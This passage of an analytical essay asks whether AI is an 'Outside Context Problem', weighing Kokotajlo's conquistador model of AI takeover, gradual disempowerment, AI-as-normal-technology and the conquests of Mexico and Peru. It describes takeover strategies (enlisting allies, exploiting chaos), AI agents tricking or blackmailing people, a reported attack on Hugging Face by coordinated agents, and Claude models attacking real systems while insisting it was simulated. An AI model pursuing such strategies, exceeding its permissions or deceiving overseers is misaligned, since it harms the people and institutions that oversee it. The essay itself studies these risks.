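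In June 2026, however, *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quoted Hinton as saying that AI systems are "beings like us" and already conscious. This conflicts less than it seems to with his description of them as alien. In his abstract for another lecture, *Living with Alien Beings*, Hinton promises to attack the idea that language models are "just stochastic parrots", meaning programs that string words together without understanding. He also rejects the idea that AIs cannot have real desires. By "alien", then, he seems to mean mainly that AIs are beings with minds that did not come about through biology, and not that people could never understand them.

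### How a small force can take over a large society

People often doubt that an AI could take over the world because it would start with so little. It would presumably begin in a laboratory, with no army and not much money, so they think it would need godlike intelligence or technology to overpower everyone else combined. Daniel Kokotajlo called this model of conquest too simple in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave in June 2020. His counterexamples were Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513.

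1. Taking over a society means getting its people to obey. People tend to obey the claimant they expect others to obey, so the newcomer tries to become the obvious one to settle on.
2. The newcomer does not have to fight everybody at once. It can begin with one rival and enlist that rival's enemies.
3. Each victory brings more allies, whom the newcomer can use in the next battle. Some rivals change sides without fighting.
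4. The newcomer therefore needs enough of an advantage to win the early contests, but it never has to be stronger than all its opponents together.
5. An AI with a moderate advantage could grow in the same way.

Much of the argument depends on the conquerors' advantage having been moderate. Kokotajlo points out that their guns took about two minutes to reload, that many Spaniards in Mexico swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth, and that Cortés's force was nearly destroyed several times. He puts local allies at 98 per cent of that force while the war was still going on.

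Kokotajlo guesses that experience, rather than equipment, explains the result. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons, trained them and gone home, even though they knew the country far better. The Spaniards and Portuguese had been arriving among strangers for decades, while the people they met had no practice in receiving such visitors.

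No AI has experience of taking over a world, but Kokotajlo suggests that higher intelligence might make up for this. That is a guess, and the argument depends heavily on it. However, a language model can draw on the written record of most known conquests, which is an advantage over Pizarro, who could not read.

Kokotajlo expects an AI takeover to be mostly non-military. He imagines some people with AI advisers defeating other people, after which the advisers turn out to be the real rulers. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, similarly expects some AI agents to pursue objectives of their own and to get people's help "by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing them".

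The third step strongly affects how fast a newcomer grows. Suppose it can beat a rival twice its own size, suffers no losses, and recruits half of each defeated force. It then doubles with every victory, and after 14 victories it is more than 10,000 times its original size. If it is just as strong in battle for its size but recruits only one in twenty, it grows by a tenth with each victory and needs 97 victories to pass the same size.

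In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, one participant said that conquest may spread like an epidemic, so that once the conquerors' advantage passes some threshold, the size of their empire depends on how many people there are to conquer. He added that the richest people in the world are not a million times cleverer than the average, and Kokotajlo agreed. This makes it hard to know in advance that an AI's advantage is small enough to be safe, because near the threshold a slight difference determines whether an expedition fails or wins an empire.

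### Disease, luck and allies with plans of their own

Kokotajlo's critics first objected that smallpox and other Old World diseases were mainly responsible for the conquests in the Americas. He replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that even in the Americas it helped the conquerors indirectly, by weakening and disrupting the empires. He did not believe it could have reduced the empires' strength by more than about 90 per cent.

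Kokotajlo estimates that the conquerors beat empires about 10,000 times larger than their own forces. If disease removed 90 per cent of an empire's strength, the conquerors still faced odds of 1,000 to one. But a society in which nine people in ten have died may have no working chain of command, so its strength might have fallen by 99.9 per cent. The odds would then be ten to one, which the conquerors could perhaps have overcome with good tactics and a few horses.

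For a time Kokotajlo accepted the caveat that small forces can do this "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but he withdrew it after reading three long histories of the conquests. Even if the caveat were true, it would not be very comforting, since an AI could wait for such times or help bring them about.

Another objection is that Kokotajlo chose his cases for their outcome. History has many spectacular conquerors, and picking three of them makes conquest look easy. Kokotajlo replied that three such men from one corner of Europe within a few decades could hardly be a coincidence. When he knew only about Cortés and Pizarro, he had also predicted that a third case would exist, and he found Afonso after twenty minutes of searching.

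The prediction deserves some credit, but a search for successes cannot show how common they are. When someone asked Kokotajlo about would-be conquistadors who failed, he guessed that between six and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and starved, and said there had probably been failed attempts on India too. Pánfilo de Narváez, for example, marched about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them reached Mexico alive eight years later. Kokotajlo's answer is that there was no other great empire for these men to conquer. That may be right, and it fits his model, in which the newcomer needs somebody else's state to take over. But his argument still shows only that such takeovers can happen, without estimating how often.

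The objection about allies is more serious. Another participant in the discussion, drawing on the book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, pointed out that many of the peoples of Mexico were enemies of one another and sought allies against whichever local power was strongest. On this account, they were partly using Cortés to fight their own wars. The Spaniards at first left most local rulers in place and collected tribute through them, and the Tlaxcalans, who had fought on Cortés's side, kept a favoured status afterwards.

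A sceptic in the same discussion concluded that newcomers can find help in the first stage of a war, but that conquering one region does not make the next one easier. Kokotajlo replied that if ruling territory usually cost more than it brought in, no empire would ever have grown. The sceptic then asked why there has never been a world empire. Kokotajlo answered that as an empire grows, messages take longer to arrive and its people become harder to hold together. Someone else put the limit for the largest premodern empires at roughly 60 million people, and noted that the Mongols, who reached about 110 million, split within a generation.

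Neither obstacle looks as serious for software. Copies of a program can exchange messages across the world in a fraction of a second, and they may be more alike than a khan's generals were. There is already some evidence of cohesion. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) cites an investigation of an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents used an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some risked doing worse at their own tasks to produce information that the others could use. This is far from governing anything, but it is the sort of cooperation that the Mongol princes could not sustain.

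The allies' separate aims therefore do little to weaken the comparison. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons for allying with the Spaniards, and Mexico still ended up under Spanish rule. Companies and governments that adopt AI to get ahead of their rivals have good reasons too, and an AI could take over without any of them wanting it to. A more serious difference is that AIs come from several competing developers and may not form one side. If they don't, humans might play them off against each other, as the peoples of Mexico tried to do with the Spaniards.

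The discussion also touched on Banks's first condition. One participant recalled Jared Diamond's argument that the conquistadors did things outside their hosts' frame of reference, such as inviting an emperor to a meeting and kidnapping him. He saw in this a weak form of the uncontainability that Yudkowsky describes. Another answered that the Incas understood deception perfectly well. Pizarro's plan was therefore probably one that the emperor could have grasped if somebody had explained it to him, and he was captured because he misjudged how likely it was. (Vortigern, similarly, had no need of new concepts.)

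### A newcomer raised on its hosts' writing

The comparison with contact between civilisations is weakest on the question of origin. Aliens, Spaniards and Saxons all developed elsewhere, whereas engineers build machine intelligence among the people it might displace and train it largely on what those people have written.

Machine intelligence differs from an invading civilisation in ways that help both the newcomer and its hosts. Pizarro needed interpreters and knew little about Inca politics when he arrived, whereas a language model is trained on its hosts' languages, laws and history. But unlike the Incas, the hosts can examine the newcomer's internal workings and try to shape its goals before they deploy it.

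The value of examining an AI system depends partly on whether its developers can understand what they find, and Pachocki doubts that they fully can. He describes AI as "grown more than designed" because developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, then study the result much as neuroscientists study a brain. He writes that because this process differs so much from the one that produced human intelligence, nobody can assume that the machine holds human principles or extends them to new situations as a person would.

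Pierucci and colleagues observe that people who call AI alien may mean different things. Pachocki is referring mainly to the machine's origin and its uneven abilities. Other writers mean that its goals might differ from human ones, or that it might have ideas no human would have thought of but that humans could follow once they heard them. None of these meanings requires a concept that people lack, but Pierucci and colleagues ask whether a language model might also use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists.

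They write M for all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and H for those that people can adequately relate to concepts of their own. The remainder,

X = M \ H,

contains what they call xeno-representations. As an illustration they invent a feature inside a model that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. A person might label it "expectation violated". The model might be tracking something more exact, which the label only approximates.

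The mathematical argument is that there are more possible distinctions than possible descriptions. A distinction divides a model's internal states into those that have some property and those that do not. If there are infinitely many states, there are uncountably many ways to divide them but only countably many finite descriptions, so most divisions have no description. A real computer has a finite number of states, N, and therefore 2^N divisions, most of which are far too complicated for anyone to write down.

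This is correct, but it reveals very little about language models. Ten light switches have 1,024 possible settings, which can be divided in 2^1,024 ways, a number with 309 digits. Nobody has a concept for most of those divisions, but that is no reason to think the switches are an alien mind. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most possible divisions are arbitrary and that a model never uses them. They expect models trained on human writing to share many human concepts, and they leave it to experiments to determine whether X contains anything important.

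Their better argument is that research usually starts with a human concept, such as refusal or deception, and looks for whatever corresponds to it in the model. This will find human concepts whether or not there are others. They propose starting instead with structures that turn up reliably and that change the model's behaviour when altered. If attempts to say what such a structure means keep failing or giving conflicting answers, it becomes a candidate for X.

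Even a good candidate for an alien concept would show only that no human has the concept yet. Röntgen called his rays X because he did not know what they were, and physicists worked it out within two decades. Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples of xeno-representations, so for now the case for alien concepts rests on the fact that few people have searched for them in the right way.

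Marks, Lindsey and Olah take the opposite view in their persona selection model, which Pierucci and colleagues summarise. On their account, a language model first learns from human writing to simulate many characters. Further training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users meet. If this account is complete, the Assistant's beliefs and goals can be studied in roughly the terms people use for one another. Marks and his colleagues put this possibility at one end of a range. At the other end is the "shoggoth" view, named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, in which the underlying model has purposes of its own and merely plays the Assistant.

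Some of the strangest recent behaviour fits the human end of that range fairly well. Pierucci and colleagues describe an investigation by the AI company Anthropic of tests in which its Claude models attacked real computer systems, although their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access. One model found considerable evidence that it had reached the real internet but kept asserting that everything was simulated. Another decided that it must be inside a complete replica of the internet, which Anthropic described as biased reasoning towards a conclusion that let it continue the task. People rationalise in the same way. Pierucci and colleagues say explicitly that the episode is not evidence of alien concepts. It does show that a model's account of its own reasons can be unreliable, as a person's can.

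In the contact comparison, a machine with a familiar psychology would be less reassuring than it sounds, because people can fully understand a stronger party and still lose their country to it. The Incas had the same kind of brain as the Spaniards who conquered them, and had no trouble understanding a desire for gold. Whether models think in alien ways matters more for an Outside Context Problem in Banks's sense, and for anyone who hopes to learn a machine's goals before it is too strong to correct.

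Models may also become less human as training changes. They first learn mostly from human writing, but developers then reward them for completing difficult tasks, and a model can succeed at a task without thinking about it as a person would. Pachocki warns that under enough of this pressure, a model that starts with well-meaning thoughts can learn to bend them to fit the goal. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Lee, Cho and Kiela on programs that had learned to communicate in a human language. When the researchers then rewarded the programs only for success at a shared task, the programs' messages drifted away from that language, though the programs could still use them. The messages drifted less when the researchers added constraints that tied them to ordinary grammar and meaning.

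## The case that machine intelligence is not an Outside Context Problem

The contact comparison assumes that something stronger arrives and that people cannot absorb it. Critics can reply that people have discussed thinking machines for more than 160 years, so the idea is hardly new. They can also argue that AI may be a technology like electricity, which societies absorb slowly. A third objection to Banks's phrase, though not a comforting one, is that people may lose control of their future without anyone arriving to take it.

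### A letter to a New Zealand newspaper

In June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" by Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. *Darwin Among the Machines* begins with the lever, the wedge and the pulley, which Butler treated as the earliest forms of a mechanical life that was evolving as animals had. He expected machines to overtake people eventually and to keep them much as people keep horses and dogs. He thought people might be better off that way, but he recommended destroying every machine immediately.

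Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* that Butler reused the idea in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, and that Darwin was offended. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, cited the novel in a 1951 talk in Manchester, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, described the intelligence explosion in a 1965 paper. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

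By 1965, the literature already described the event, a mechanism for it, its likely result and the main difficulty in surviving it. Banks's islanders had no such account of the ship before it arrived. If their priests had been arguing about steam for a century, and some had warned that whoever mastered it would rule the bay, nobody would say the ship was outside their context. On a plain reading, machine intelligence therefore does not meet the first condition of an Outside Context Problem.

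The usual reply is that having a word for something is different from understanding it, as *Erewhon* illustrates. The people in the novel read a treatise on the danger of machines, believe it, and destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, a cutoff they choose after years of arguing over whether to spare a mangle that washerwomen liked. They destroy the mangle too, because the treatise convinced them that machines were dangerous but gave them no way to tell which ones.

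Turing and Good knew far more than Butler. In 1950 Turing proposed that engineers build a simple machine and educate it like a child, which is roughly what happened. But neither he nor Good could have told a government what to inspect or forbid. A few people can also have an idea long before their society acts on it. These early warnings reached few people, and some of Butler's reviewers took his chapters on machines for a joke about Darwin.

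This reply supports only a weaker version of the first condition. People still don't know what means a superintelligence might use, as in the example of the air conditioner drawing, but they have known the general idea for generations and can at least ask sensible questions about it. Anyone who applies Banks's phrase to AI has to mean that kind of partial ignorance. The argument from definition also settles what to call the event without showing how dangerous it is.

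### Electricity took forty years

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that its effects on the economy and society will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can still have large effects.

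Their argument depends on separating methods, applications and adoption. A method is a technique such as the large language model, an application is a product somebody builds with it, and adoption is people's decision to use the product. Better methods can appear suddenly, but they have no effect on the economy until somebody builds applications and people adopt them, and each of those steps has its own speed limit.

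AI applications develop slowly because developers often have to learn from mistakes in the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, and losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated feedback, since better cars could drive in more places and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because mistakes could kill people. Laboratory tests are a poor substitute for real-world experience. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in its own tests but then missed two thirds of the cases. The tool's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

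Adoption is slow because people have to change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The study put the resulting gain in overall labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, even though this corresponds to a 25 per cent gain in each hour of use.

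The slowest step is reorganising work around the new technology, as it was with electricity. The economic historian Paul David found that electric power barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* quotes his explanation that replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable. Owners at first kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building and swapped only the steam engine for a dynamo. The large gains came in the 1920s, when they gave machines their own motors and could arrange the floor to suit the work. For steam, the IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine.

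Narayanan applied the argument to programmers in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July. He estimates that writing code was only about a third of their job. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing it, delivering it and taking responsibility for it. If a 30-day project includes ten days of coding and an AI agent does the coding ten times faster, the project takes 21 days, which raises productivity by about 43 per cent. The project would still take 20 days if the coding were instant.

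He also thinks companies have confused ability with reliability. Over roughly two years, AI agents became far more accurate on tests, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points on his team's measures. An agent that is 70 per cent accurate might always succeed at the same seven tasks in ten, and a company could safely give it those tasks. But if it fails at random three times in ten on any task, it will complete a job with five such steps only about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

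Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI will outmatch people, because people will have AI as well. They argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that humans have always got theirs from tools. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI. They admit that chess is an exception, since a human partner can hardly improve on the machine's moves, but they expect few important tasks to be like it. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is bold, because other writers expect some of the worst surprises in that area.

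Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to control AI much as they control other risky software, by giving it access only to what it needs, monitoring it and installing automatic cut-offs. They also expect companies to give it more responsibility gradually, so a robot that steals paperclips when told to fetch some quickly would not get a more important job. This argument is persuasive for stupid machines, but a machine that behaved well in small jobs in order to get a large one would be promoted too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that detecting deception is an engineering problem, and that other AI can help with it. People who expect superintelligence reply that such a machine would be better at deceiving than the detectors would be at catching it. The underlying disagreement is about whether one system can become far more capable than everything around it.

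### What would count against the normal view

In their April 2025 conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked Narayanan what would change his mind. One example he gave was an AI that had learned a real-world skill, such as planning a wedding, mostly in the laboratory. Another was a general assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, that could send emails and book flights and worked well from the start, which he said would be "a big shift". His views would also change substantially if there were evidence that AI companies were letting their own systems run teams and move large sums of money.

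In July 2026 he still thought the framework correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, such as AI that builds better AI. He argued that even this would not remove the outside limits, because a new medical treatment needs trials that can take 10 to 15 years, whoever designs it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which he and Kapoor published in September 2025, admits that the thesis might be wrong and that self-improving AI would make this more likely. It adds that if the thesis is wrong, it is probably entirely wrong.

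Some critics object mainly to the word "normal". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, reads Narayanan as expecting machines that can replace people in much of what they do to arrive gradually, and argues that "normal" is the wrong word for that. The guide partly agrees, saying that *AI as Technology* would have been a better title in an ideal world. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that the essay is popular because people want it to be true. They probably do, but that doesn't affect whether the essay is right.

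Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, disputed the prediction about forecasting. He argued that evolution on the African savanna did not select people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think human forecasters are near the limit of what is possible. The guide replies that human ability comes from training and tools, including AI, and grows as they improve. This answers Alexander only where a person working with AI does better than the AI alone. That is no longer true in chess, and nobody can tell from first principles how many other activities will follow.

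Cotra's objection is more damaging. She pointed out that it will take a long time for AI to do *every* job, because the most cautious hospitals and law firms will hold out, but that a catastrophe needs only *one* place where people use it recklessly. She also worried that AI companies would use their systems mainly to speed up AI research. Very little would then change outside until a far more capable system came out, and everyone else would experience that as sudden. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believes much of the learning has to happen in real use. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, builds on the same point with the question "What if AGI Can't Be Developed in an Ivory Tower?" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do whatever people can.)

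The steamship in Banks's story was also a normal technology, and its arrival was sudden only for the islanders. Slow diffusion protects people who are part of the process, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect nearly everyone to be, but Cotra's scenario would put most of the world in the islanders' position. Their essay also leaves out military AI, reasonably, because it involves secret capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. But the men who landed on the island carried guns, so the essay omits the part of the subject that most resembles Banks's story.

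Narayanan also concedes a point to Vinge. He told Cotra that a world of companies run entirely by AI lies beyond a "horizon", and that people today lack the knowledge to imagine it, just as nobody in the 1770s could have predicted electricity. Vinge had rejected the word "horizon" as too mild, but Narayanan may like it for that mildness.

### Adoption in 2026

Recent figures for the United States mostly fit the normal view. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Census Bureau data showing that 25.0 per cent of business establishments use AI and 28.2 per cent expect to within six months. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 per cent. The Census Bureau counts any establishment that uses AI in any business function, so a plumber who uses it to write invoices counts the same as a bank that rebuilt a department around it.

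How often people use AI, and for what, is a better measure of how far it has changed their work. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. These figures are from 2024 and 2025, and use may have deepened since.

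Adoption is still quick by the standards of electricity. If use kept rising by 3.2 percentage points every six months, as businesses expect, half of all establishments would use AI in about four years. Businesses may be underestimating the growth, since actual use is now 2.3 points above what they predicted six months ago. AI also does not require replacing factories, which was the main cause of the delay Paul David described. Companies can run it on computers they already own, and small, standardised technologies generally spread faster than large, complicated ones. Forty years may be too long an estimate even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the steps.

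The effect on jobs has been small so far. Economists at Goldman Sachs, cited by Lichtenberg, counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The monthly number fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. These counts exclude jobs that companies never filled, and they include cuts for which AI was only an excuse.

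Slow adoption can still have sudden effects. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes research by Joseph Briggs, a Goldman economist, who found that companies have historically delayed layoffs from automation until downturns. The bank expects the present pattern of little hiring and little firing to last another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). If Briggs is right, companies could spend years learning to manage without certain workers and then dismiss many of them in the same few months.

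The adoption figures are strong evidence against the prediction that AI would have transformed the whole economy by now. They help much less in choosing between Narayanan's and Cotra's views, because both expect modest use outside the AI companies at this stage. Figures on how much authority those companies give their own systems would be a better test, and Narayanan and Cotra agreed that companies should have to disclose this kind of information.

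### Losing control without an arrival

Cotra also asked Narayanan about a world in which human chief executives are in charge only on paper, because they have to let AI make the decisions when all their competitors do. He answered that "we're definitely headed for that world" but was not sure it was a safety risk. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that it is one, because humanity could permanently lose control of its future through many small, sensible decisions, without a sudden jump in AI ability or any machine plotting to take over.

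This argument starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to run. People exert some deliberate control by voting and choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because others depend on them. Employers need workers, governments need soldiers and taxpayers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. If machines can take over all these roles, that influence shrinks even if every machine does exactly what its owner wants.

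Competition drives the process in the economy. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that does not, and a manager who insists on understanding every decision slows the company down. As wages become a smaller share of income, ordinary people's wishes have less effect on what companies produce. More and more of the economy can then consist of machines and their owners supplying one another.

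A state could grow richer while this happened. Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which 60 is wages, and taxes all income at 30 per cent. The government collects 30, of which 18 comes from wages. If AI then doubles the country's income to 200 while wages fall to 20, the government collects 60, of which only 6 comes from wages. Its revenue has doubled, but the share from wage-earners has fallen from three fifths to a tenth. If machines also do the work of its soldiers, police and clerks, the government has much less reason to fear a strike or a mutiny. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since many of their governments can safely ignore their citizens. Norway is an exception, but it was a firmly established democracy before it found oil.

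Until now, culture has depended on people to write the songs, repeat the rumours and teach the children, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to run out of believers. AI can write, recommend and converse on a scale that no group of people can match. Ideas could then spread because they suit AI systems or the companies that own them, and the harm they do to people could limit them less than it does now.

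The economy, the state and culture also affect one another. In the past, when one of them served people badly, people could often use another to correct it, as when voters made governments regulate factories. But companies that no longer need many workers can still pay for lobbying and advertising. A government that depends on those companies for revenue has less reason to restrain them, and culture made mostly by AI may persuade people that nothing is wrong. Strengthening one of the three to control the others can also backfire. For example, a government that takes over the machines to protect its people from companies then depends even less on its people.

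*Gradual Disempowerment* cites several forerunners. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "slow-rolling catastrophe" as machine learning made people better at getting what they can measure. In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a gradual handover in which companies automate to act faster and prefer to trade with other automated companies, until the automated industries can sustain themselves without people, and people die. Butler's letter could also be listed, since his machines never revolt and people come to depend on them.

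### Objections to the gradual account

Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the first step, that people stop being needed. They argue that as machines take over some tasks, the value of those tasks falls and people move to others. There is some evidence for this in radiology. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon do better. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital that now uses more than 250 AI models, has since hired 55 per cent more radiologists. Narayanan also cites cash machines, which made it cheap for banks to open branches, and the branches needed tellers.

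In each of these cases the machine could do only part of the job, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with machines that could also do whatever work people moved to next. Something similar happened to horses. Railways created more work for them, because goods still had to be carried from the station, but then motor vehicles could do that too, and within a few decades most working horses had gone. The example of the radiologists shows that people are still needed, but not that they always will be.

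Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI may concentrate power, increase inequality and weaken democracy. They consider these risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They note that competition once made steamboats, mines and clothing factories dangerous, and that regulation forced companies to bear the costs of their carelessness. Regulation worked well in these cases, but the governments that passed those laws depended on the votes and labour of the people they were protecting. Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens when governments no longer depend on their citizens in this way.

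*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two scenarios, one by Kulveit and colleagues and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which AI slowly erodes political and economic systems until they may collapse. It points out that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. It is fair to question this assumption, because AI needs chip factories, power stations and long supply chains, and a society that is falling apart might not keep them running. The problem looks more serious for Kasirzadeh's scenario than for that of Kulveit and colleagues, in which the economy could be thriving but no longer serving people.

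A simpler objection is that loyal machines would warn their owners and help them avoid the outcome. They might, and this could matter a great deal if governments acted on the warnings together. But a single company that heeds the warning by keeping its expensive human staff may go bankrupt and lose its customers to competitors that had the same warning.

The gradual account may also involve sudden change. People's bargaining power can decline a little each year without anyone testing it. If a general strike then leaves the lights on and the shops full, everyone learns at once that the strikers have nothing left to withhold. Christiano also expected "sudden breakdowns" once influence-seeking patterns dominate a system. The loss would have taken decades, but the people who suffered it might remember it as happening on a particular day.

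### What each argument denies

The three arguments reject different parts of Banks's idea, and none of them rejects all four conditions.

| Condition | Long discussion since 1863 | AI as normal technology | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody conceived of it | Denies | Accepts for what lies beyond the "horizon" | Denies in part, by describing the process in advance |
| Sudden, from outside | Takes no position | Denies | Denies |
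| Far outmatches the society | Takes no position | Denies, because people have AI too | Accepts for the later stages |
| Ends or remakes the society | Takes no position | Expects great change, under human control | Accepts |

A critic cannot simply combine these arguments, because some of them conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people will stay in control contradicts what Kulveit and colleagues expect, and Narayanan's horizon is hard to reconcile with the claim that people have understood the subject since Butler. The two accounts of slow change agree only that machine intelligence fails the second condition, which requires a problem to arrive suddenly and from outside. That is the condition it is most likely to fail, at least on the "from outside" half, because people are building it themselves. Whether it will be sudden is less certain. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, failing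 this condition does not protect people, since a society can lose everything the islanders lost without a sudden arrival from outside.

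## What happened to societies that met a much stronger one

Historians know a good deal about real peoples in the position of Banks's fictional islanders. The conquests of Mexico and Peru, two of those behind Kokotajlo's argument about AI, fit Banks's claim that such a meeting usually ends a civilisation. Japan and Ethiopia do not, and comparing the cases helps show which of the four conditions caused the harm.

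### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

The Mexica, whom later writers called Aztecs, ruled much of Mexico from Tenochtitlan, an island city in a lake. They had some warning of the Spaniards. *Burying the White Gods* (Townsend, 2003) reports that their ruler, Moctezuma, posted lookouts along the coast after the first sighting of a Spanish ship in 1517. When Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, Moctezuma sent painters to record the number of men, boats and "deer", their nearest word for horses. Messengers then reported on every stage of the Spaniards' march.

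Cortés learned through interpreters that many of Moctezuma's subjects hated paying him tribute. He scuttled his ships so that his men could not turn back, and marched inland with fifteen horses. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Mexica, fought him briefly and then joined him. Cortés wrote that he had burnt more than ten of their villages, and Townsend thinks this persuaded them to join, since they could not risk having a second powerful enemy. But they also had plans of their own. A review on the history website Not Even Past summarises the historian Matthew Restall's case that the Tlaxcalans chose the route to the capital and planned the massacre of the lords of Cholula on the way. Cortés told his king that he had ordered the massacre to prevent treachery.

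In November 1519 Moctezuma let the Spaniards and many hundreds of Tlaxcalans into Tenochtitlan, a city of about a quarter of a million people. Townsend argues that this made political sense, because Moctezuma knew by then that the Spaniards won battles on open ground, and a long, bloody fight near the capital would have encouraged his subjects to rebel even if he eventually won.

Cortés claimed that he arrested Moctezuma within a week or so and ruled through him for months. Townsend doubts this, because the Spaniards depended on the city for food. She dates the arrest to about April 1520, when Pánfilo de Narváez had just landed with some 900 men and orders to seize Cortés. Cortés marched to the coast, beat Narváez and recruited most of his soldiers. While he was away, the men he had left in the city massacred worshippers at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. The Spaniards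 fled by night along the causeways at the end of June, losing between 400 and 600 of their own men and at least a thousand Tlaxcalan allies.

Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan that autumn. It killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, after 80 days on the throne, and Maxixcatzin, a Tlaxcalan lord who had helped make the alliance with Cortés. Ten more Spanish ships arrived with men, horses and powder. By the end of April 1521 Cortés had 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and some 700 foot soldiers. Estimates of his local allies in the siege range from 50,000 to 200,000, so the Spaniards made up roughly 0.5 to 2 per cent of the attackers.

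The siege lasted eleven weeks. At the end of June the Mexica captured at least 40 Spaniards in one battle, and many of the Spaniards' allies went home. The allies later came back, and the usual explanation is that Mexica priests had promised victory within eight days and it did not come. Townsend points out that in Cortés's account they came back just after another ship had landed with powder and crossbows. The city fell on 13 August.

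### Peru, from 1532

The Inca ruler Huayna Capac also had warning. Macmillan's *The Fall of the Incas*, a university textbook, says that he heard of foreigners in the north, expected them to come south, and on his deathbed urged his successor to make peace with them. PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* dates his death to 1528, during an epidemic in his camp.

Most histories attribute the death that split the Inca empire to smallpox, which had spread overland ahead of the Spaniards. McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez (2013), in *Why Blame Smallpox?*, question the diagnosis, and others have proposed bartonellosis, a disease native to the Andes. If it was bartonellosis, the death had nothing to do with Europeans, and Francisco Pizarro's success owed even more to luck than the smallpox account suggests.

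Huayna Capac's sons Huascar and Atahualpa fought a civil war over the throne. Atahualpa had just won the war when Pizarro marched inland in 1532 with 168 men. Atahualpa had tens of thousands of soldiers camped near the town of Cajamarca, and let the Spaniards approach. On 16 November he went to meet them in the square with several thousand followers, few of whom carried weapons. The Spaniards charged out of the surrounding buildings with horses and guns, killed perhaps 2,000 people or more, and captured him without losing a man.

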